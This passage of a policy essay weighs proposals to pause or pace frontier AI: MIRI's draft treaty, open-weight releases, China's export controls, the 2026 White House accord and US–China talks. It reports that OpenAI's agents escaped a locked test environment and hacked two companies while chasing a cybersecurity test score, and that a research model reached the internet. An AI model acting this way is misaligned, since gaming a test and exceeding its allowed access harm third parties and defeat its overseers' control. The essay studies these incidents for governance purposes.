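Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than their quarrel suggested, since both wanted targeted legal measures against illicit distillation. They disagreed about whether wide access to powerful models favours defenders or attackers. Amodei thought attackers might well gain more, above all in biology, where a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

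Computer security offers evidence for both views. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Chinese hackers had already used a hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. Defenders probably gain where they can repair flaws quickly, but many organisations can't.

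Both sides also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose customers to free ones. Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed the letter earn more when other firms run models themselves.

Amodei's third measure would in practice allow governments to stop some open-weight releases. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside experts test every model above a compute threshold and that the government block or reverse any release that failed to meet safety standards. For open weights, only blocking would work. He also accepted that the tests would have to be global, with China taking part, and thought that might be possible because China too would suffer from a biological attack.

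### Whether a pause on developers would be enough

The facts accepted in both the letter and Amodei's reply limit what a pause could do, although neither document was about a pause. Every model that developers have already published would stay in circulation, so a pause could stop publicly available capability from rising but could not lower it.

Defenders of a pause can reply that only a few companies, all easy to name, can train new open-weight models near the frontier. In 2026 the leading developers of these models were Chinese. An agreement that bound them along with the American leaders would delay the next Kimi or GLM as surely as the next Claude. On this view, open release adds millions of users but hardly any parties that the agreement would need to include.

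Whether a ban on large training runs would have stopped these releases depends on its compute limit. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. A limit of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold Anthropic now recommends for regulation, would have allowed both models, while a limit of 10^24 would have blocked them.

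Post-training is a harder test. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, which added roughly nine points on Epoch AI's index, from 133 for V3 to 142 for the May 2025 version of R1. That is slightly more than the gap between open and closed models in early 2026. The post-training took an estimated 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of what V3 had needed. About 220 H100s could do that in three months, at a cost of about $1 million.

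Some of that gain probably can't be repeated, because V3 had little training in step-by-step reasoning and today's open-weight models have a lot. But further gains seem possible. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and wrote that "every gain comes from post-training" on the same base model (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai was trying to improve coding, but the model also scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability.

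Moonshot is less optimistic about post-training. In its technical report on Kimi K3, summarised in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it argued that open-weight developers who keep refining base models of about the same size will converge with one another while the best closed models pull further ahead. Moonshot had just built a much larger base model, so it had an interest in making this argument, but refinement plausibly brings diminishing returns. During a pause, though, the closed models would not be pulling ahead. It would then matter whether post-training could push an existing model past the agreed limit, and nobody knows how far it could take Kimi K3.

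The staff at DeepSeek and Z.ai were also working on base models they had built themselves, so neither case shows that an outsider with 220 chips and a downloaded model could do as well. Still, many more organisations could try this than could train a frontier model, and a cluster of that size is easy to hide among ordinary computers.

A pause on large training runs would therefore delay new base models, but people could still improve the published ones. To prevent that, an agreement would also have to restrict post-training, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does. Most of the people affected by that restriction would have had no part in negotiating the agreement.

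### China's policy on open releases

Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing's position on them matters more than any other government's. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cautioned against reading too much into that statement, since Xi's next point was the need for security and control. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the Ministry of Commerce was already talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

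On 16 October the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban the export of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Other technologies would be restricted, so companies could still export them if they complied with the rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) added that the draft applies when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use models that run on a Chinese company's servers.

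China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reported that restrictions could apply to models with 2 trillion parameters or more, which would include Kimi K3. That figure needs caution because it does not appear in the state news agency Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). According to Xinhua, technology already public through open source would be exempt, which is sensible because no export rule could retrieve Kimi K3. The public comment period ended on 15 November.

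The draft would control who receives Chinese models but not how capable they become, so it is not a step towards a pause. It does suggest that a single government could withhold most near-frontier open-weight releases. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now.

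DeepSeek has meanwhile adopted limits of its own. On 3 December it published a policy that keeps open weights as its normal practice but requires separate approval for releasing them, ChinaTechNews reported. Before any such release, DeepSeek will test the model without external safeguards for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. It then places the model in one of three tiers:

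| Tier | How the model compares in an area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of critical dangers, measures to reduce risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | Approval by the committee, and proof of a safety margin below critical thresholds |

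Because the tiers are relative, other developers' releases change what DeepSeek may publish. If Moonshot released a model that was better at hacking, a DeepSeek model in L2 for that risk could drop to L1 without becoming any safer. This is somewhat logical, since a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is public. But if every developer followed such a policy, the least cautious would set the standard for the rest.

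## A draft treaty built on two states and a compute threshold

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would restrict both the companies that train frontier models and the people who modify published ones. The researchers want to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

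They cite the 1963 test ban only when discussing whether to bring large groups of chips under control before small ones, noting that its negotiators left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. Their precedent for a numerical limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. They don't use either treaty to argue about the number of parties. They propose to handle that problem by having two governments begin, then recruiting or blocking everyone else.

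### Two governments with vetoes

Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus, so each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and reviews training runs. Its director can change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later.

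Those other nations could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, whereas all members of the 1963 treaty vote on amendments. Scher and colleagues argue that a small group can adapt the rules faster. *Article IV*, an earlier version of the training rules on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It* by MIRI's leaders, let two-thirds of a council approve exceptions. The November draft instead gives each Council member a veto.

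Any member may request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the Council has to approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could also use their vetoes to block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent monitoring of declared data centres and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts. It limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, about the number Washington long wanted on Soviet territory.

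Scher and colleagues did not include a rule for entry into force. The obvious choice would be to require ratification only by the two Council members. This would avoid the problem that still keeps the 1996 test ban from taking effect, which is that 44 specific states must all ratify it.

### Three limits on training

Article IV restricts training according to how much compute it uses. The last two columns assume the same chip speed and rental price as the earlier estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

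| Limit | Rule | H100s for three months | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | 3 | $14,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training above this | 32 | $140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training above this | 320 | $1.4 million |

In the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

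The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, well below the frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. The researchers would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. They admit to "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

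The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to restrict changes to models that developers have already released. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them open-weight. They thought it was feasible to stop large modifications to these models, but not to stop people from using them. The limit would have prevented DeepSeek from turning V3 into the May 2025 version of R1, because that post-training took about seven times as much compute as the draft allows.

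However, the limit as written applies to each training run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs in a declared data centre, but not on chips they didn't know about.

### Gathering the chips

Article V requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to house them in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather all such clusters.

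Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. One method is to connect groups of chips with slow cables, because training needs much more communication between chips than running a model does. A facility would have to turn off its chips if inspectors could not verify how it was using them.

Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The arithmetic is right if each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, 2.5 times the speed assumed in the table above. But the same chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a group could break that limit with a cluster small enough to need no inspection. The rule on clusters therefore does much more to prevent new large models than to prevent improvements to published ones.

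The rule also applies to memory, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so holding the whole model on AI chips would require a monitored facility unless it were compressed further. This restriction would not affect smaller open-weight models.

Unlike the negotiators of 1963, Scher and colleagues propose rules that they are not sure anyone can fully verify. They expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their timetable for registering clusters puts those of 16 chips in the second year, although Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all of them.

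### Limits on research

Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover more efficient AI chips and methods for training a model on scattered computers. Scher and colleagues argue that without such restrictions, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

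The draft's research ban affects far more people than its training limits do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points. The 1963 treaty needed no comparable measures because it allowed the weapons laboratories to continue their work.

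### Why one holdout could defeat the draft

French and Chinese tests did not defeat the purpose of the 1963 treaty, because each test adds to the damage and stopping most tests prevents most of it. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, and compare one built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, stopping nine out of ten capable developers would only delay the disaster.

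They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, the next closest actor might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt "must extend to all countries".

The draft therefore needs only a few governments to agree at first, but every country would have to comply. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, Article XII would let members impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes. Other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement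 to a defensive military alliance between former rivals and finds shortcomings in the usual comparison with non-proliferation.

Khrushchev refused this kind of cooperation when Kennedy proposed joint pressure on China's nuclear programme. Most of the draft's precedents for force are also attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, such as the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Bombing a data centre in Russia or India could start a nuclear war, which is the paper's own measure of danger. Any nuclear-armed state that could train beyond the limit would therefore probably have to join, even though the draft begins with only two parties.

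### Cautious members and reckless outsiders

In a reply to critics, MIRI conceded that if only some countries joined, "the most cautious and responsible actors slow down while the reckless race ahead". Non-members could hire researchers from member countries, undercut companies that bore the cost of monitoring, and host secret projects for governments that had signed. Members that feared an outsider would win might abandon the agreement and join the race.

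MIRI answered that most of these dangers shrink if non-members lack chips. Non-members could not buy new ones, and their old ones would wear out. Members would get access to shared computing clusters, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. MIRI concluded that partial membership was "not a deal-breaker".

That reply is convincing for a country with few chips. But countries other than the United States and China have roughly 8 million H100-equivalents, by the earlier estimate, and a training run at the draft's limit needs only 320 for three months. Those chips would remain useful for years after a sales ban. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips have to join, so its defence of partial membership applies only if the countries left out have little computing power.

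The low limit adds to the difficulty. If ten developers can manage a run of 10^26 FLOP, then 100 or 1,000 could manage 10^24, depending on which of the two earlier assumptions about the distribution of compute is used. Governments would have to monitor all of them, even though most would pose little danger, since a model slightly above the limit would probably be no better than those already public.

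### Control over the world's compute

Some critics worry more about the coalition than about the holdouts. They argue that a government can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces, but AI chips do many ordinary jobs, so inspectors would have to know what each cluster was doing. Whoever ran the inspections could use them against political opponents or other countries.

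The draft treaty gives some reason for concern. In every member country, a training run that cost more than about $14,000 would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The Council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year and might be able to turn chips off remotely.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest limiting the coalition's authority to narrow purposes and making its work more transparent. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

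The comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would see the draft as certain to concentrate power now to prevent a speculative concentration later. The double veto offers some protection because neither superpower could direct the system alone, but it does little for a third country when the two agree.

### Limits that age

Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would come within the draft's limit after about four years. A month after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed had fallen 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At the higher rate, the same capability would come within the limit after just over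 a year.

The paper's answer is that the research ban would slow this progress and the technical body could lower the limits. But the ban can't affect progress made during the one or two years the paper expected to pass before the agreement begins.

Developers might also get around a training limit by letting a model do more computation each time it answers a question. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this with benchmark data. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP had to generate 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to match the score of models trained with ten times as much compute. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, although its token counts differ only 14-fold. Generating more tokens brought smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none, so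 the paper concludes that compute thresholds remain useful.

He was more worried about developers using models to write training data for later models. The cost of running one large set of benchmarks had fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, which suggests that such data is becoming very cheap. Because the draft counts the operations that adjust a model's parameters, a developer might generate excellent data first and then stay within the post-training limit. The draft does cover training in which a model repeatedly learns from its own play.

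The draft may be most out of date in its treatment of existing models. In August 2025, its authors judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much with creating superintelligence, so members could safely keep running them. They wrote that more capable models would require controls on use as well as training, and they expected controls on use to be much harder to verify. AI systems now do part of the leading companies' research, so an agreement starting today would probably need controls on use.

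### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a member could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same condition as in the 1963 treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three in the 1963 treaty. During that year it would have to give up or disable all its clusters above the 16-chip limit and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other members could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

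A coalition could probably impose these terms on a small country. If the United States or China left, the one that stayed would have to get a rival superpower to surrender its data centres. The draft also has no rule suspending the veto of a government that leaves. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

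In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommended easier terms. Finke assumed that China and the members of NATO would join, that some weaker states would not, and that members could not disable each other's chips. The most likely reason to leave would then be that an outsider had acquired enough chips to train at the agreed limit. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so Finke proposed four months' notice to let members resume in time to stay ahead. Members would also have five years to agree on conditions for relaxing the limit. If they failed, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

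Four months may be too long under a limit as low as MIRI's, because an outsider could assemble 320 H100s much faster than it could build a frontier data centre. If a holdout succeeded, Finke would let members resume training, while Scher and colleagues would have them stop the holdout, by force if necessary. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

Even an agreement among a few powers can end when one leaves. Finke cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers and allowed any one of them to terminate it for all after a minimum term. Japan eventually did so. The parties to the 1963 treaty had much less to fear from a newcomer. Members of an AI pause would lose their lead as outsiders approached the limit, so the pressure to leave would grow the longer the pause lasted.

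## Company pledges and the White House accord of 2026

No government has proposed anything like MIRI's draft, but in 2026 the five leading American developers tried to agree on safety rules among themselves. In September all five signed the same document, which does not limit training.

### Calls to slow down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It wanted any pause to be joint and verifiable, and did not offer to stop alone.

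On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, staff at several rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

More than 1,200 people signed the statement, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who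 had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later.

The statement did not commit any of the companies, since the staff signed as individuals. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it. He said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials. The signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The Future of Life Institute had given the same explanation in 2023.

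In September Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

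His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access", so that they can check its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
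3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

One company can take the first step alone, the second needs about five companies, and the third needs at least two governments. Amodei stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also warned that some of the second step's coordination would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Competition law did not constrain the governments that negotiated the 1963 treaty.

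*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. That meant the heads of three of the five leading American developers had publicly endorsed some kind of slowdown.

### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had suggested the idea to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before and then circulated a draft, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’*. The six companies, most of them fierce rivals, agreed on a text in about a week.

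Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the wording in most detail. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promised four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and that ensure the models do not hack into other systems
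- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

Training appears only in the accord's first layer, as something to monitor. A signatory may train a model of any size, as fast as it likes, provided that it monitors the model during training. A company could therefore comply fully while racing its competitors, so the accord is neither a pause nor a pacing agreement.

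The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Stan found no penalties or timeline in it. The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law later.

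Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the text. Both companies develop their own models and rent computing power to the leading developers. No Chinese developer signed either, so DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are outside the accord, as is Mistral in France.

Microsoft did sign another pledge in November, when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in backing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises ways to shut models down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that this text also lacked teeth.

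The accord counts against the idea that there are too many American developers to reach an agreement, but it required very little. The Associated Press pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to. Agreeing to continue existing practices is poor evidence that the companies would accept a burdensome limit. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the AP that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the "race dynamics".

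The signatories disagreed with the White House about what the accord had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as mission accomplished.

### Two companies that stopped on their own

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord during a pause in the company's training. Altman had already said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause training in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*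 (2026). "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on the day of the accord.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic did so mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

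Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the average rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured, six weeks corresponds to about 0.06 units on their capability scale, a little under a third of the gap between the best model and the tenth best. Progress has since sped up, so a six-week delay may now set a company back further. However, Anthropic could keep improving its existing models by post-training while it waited.

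These delays show that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, but they aren't evidence that rivals can stop together. OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, and Anthropic was protecting a valuable asset from theft, so each had reasons to stop regardless of what the others did. All the delays of known length were much shorter than the six months the Future of Life Institute had asked for.

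Amodei disclosed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He instead proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limit the pace of frontier development more generally. He described the world as having "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", which is closer to the critics' language than his own count in early 2025.

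### Why companies that want to slow down may keep racing

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose that there are two firms, and each can slow down or race. Every firm that slows makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 1 point to each of them. If one firm slows and the other races, the racer also takes customers worth 2 points from the firm that slowed. The points are invented, but they give the structure that the companies describe:

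| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Firms A and B both prefer slowing together (2 each) to racing together (0 each). But if B slows, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by slowing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by slowing. A therefore races in either case, B reasons the same way, and both get 0.

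Adding firms makes cheating more attractive. If racers share the customers whom the slower firms lose, the scores are:

| Number of firms | Each firm, if all slow | A firm that races alone | Each firm that still slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 2 |

If only one firm breaks the agreement, it gains 1 point when there are two firms, 3 when there are three, and 7 when there are five, because it takes customers from all the others. This supports the critics' view that a larger group is less likely to keep an agreement.

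The last column is better news for a pause. When one of five firms races, the other four still get 2 points each, more than the 0 they would get if everyone raced. They could put up with one holdout, much as the parties to the 1963 treaty put up with France and China. (Each of the four would still gain by joining the racer, so something would have to hold them to the agreement.)

This depends on each firm's slowdown making everyone a little safer. If a single racing firm could cause the whole disaster, as MIRI believes, the other four would gain no safety and lose their customers, leaving them at −2 each. The racer would get 8 if it ignored the chance of destroying itself.

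The tables also describe a single decision, but real companies deal with one another for years, and a company caught cheating can expect the others to start racing too. If the firms repeat the decision and detect cheating after one round, slowing is the better choice for a firm that values each round at least a certain fraction as much as the one before. That fraction is a third with two firms and seven-twelfths with five. Embedded evaluators would help by shortening the time a company can race unnoticed. But the threat of retaliation does little to deter a company that expects one round of racing to give it a permanent lead, and self-improving AI might offer such a lead.

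### Doubts about the companies' motives

The dilemma exists only if every firm would rather slow down together than race, and a company that expects to win may prefer the race. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

Musk is an obvious person for sceptics to doubt. In the same month that he incorporated xAI, he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He then built one of the world's largest data centres for the company. In 2026 he welcomed Amodei's essay and signed the accord, but neither act committed him to training less. His record is a good reason not to rely on a voluntary agreement, but the claim that he would never slow down is still a prediction, because nobody has yet offered him a binding agreement that covers his rivals.

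Some critics also suspect that the pledges serve the companies already in front. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was about to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the big AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law as "a ruse". They have good reason to worry, because companies allowed to agree on how fast to train could use the same meetings to fix prices or keep newcomers out.

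It is less clear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so a leader that slowed while its followers carried on would soon lose its advantage. A leader would benefit mainly from rules that also bound its followers, and such rules deserve the most suspicion. Self-interest does not make an agreement worthless, though, since the 1963 treaty also suited the countries that were ahead.

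### A government that can bind every company

A government can change the scores by fining any firm that races. With two firms, a fine of more than 1 point makes slowing the better choice whatever the other firm does. With five firms, the fine must be more than 7 points. The necessary fine grows with the number of firms, but this hardly matters to a government that can shut a company out of its market. The government also doesn't need to know whether a chief executive is sincere.

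The American government used this kind of power twice in the summer of 2026, without needing a new law on AI. In June it restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because they judged it similarly capable.

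The June order is only indirect evidence about a pause, however. It controlled who could use finished models, and a company can keep training its next model while its current ones are off the market. Limiting training would require officials to see inside data centres and research programmes. Nolan also reported that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. The order restricted Anthropic first, so for a time the company was held back while its rivals kept selling. A government would have to restrict all the companies at once to remove the incentive to race.

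On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the United States was "leading by a lot". A single government could have regulated the five developers, but he chose to let them police themselves. He described AI as a race against China with no second place, so his government faced much the same choice as a firm in the table.

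## The United States and China as the two necessary parties

If each government takes responsibility for its own developers, an AI pause may need only the United States and China, one party fewer than the 1963 treaty originally had. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI. They agreed to warn each other of serious incidents but did not agree to limit training.

### Three summits and a hotline

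Fudan University (2026) judged that Trump's meeting in Beijing in May had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks on strategy. A more concrete agreement followed in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials there proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security.

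By the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, not the superintelligence that MIRI's draft would forbid.

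Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for nearly five years, while Washington and Beijing have announced no talks on limiting AI training.

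Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they restrain neither country and have no verification or enforcement. She classifies them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other.

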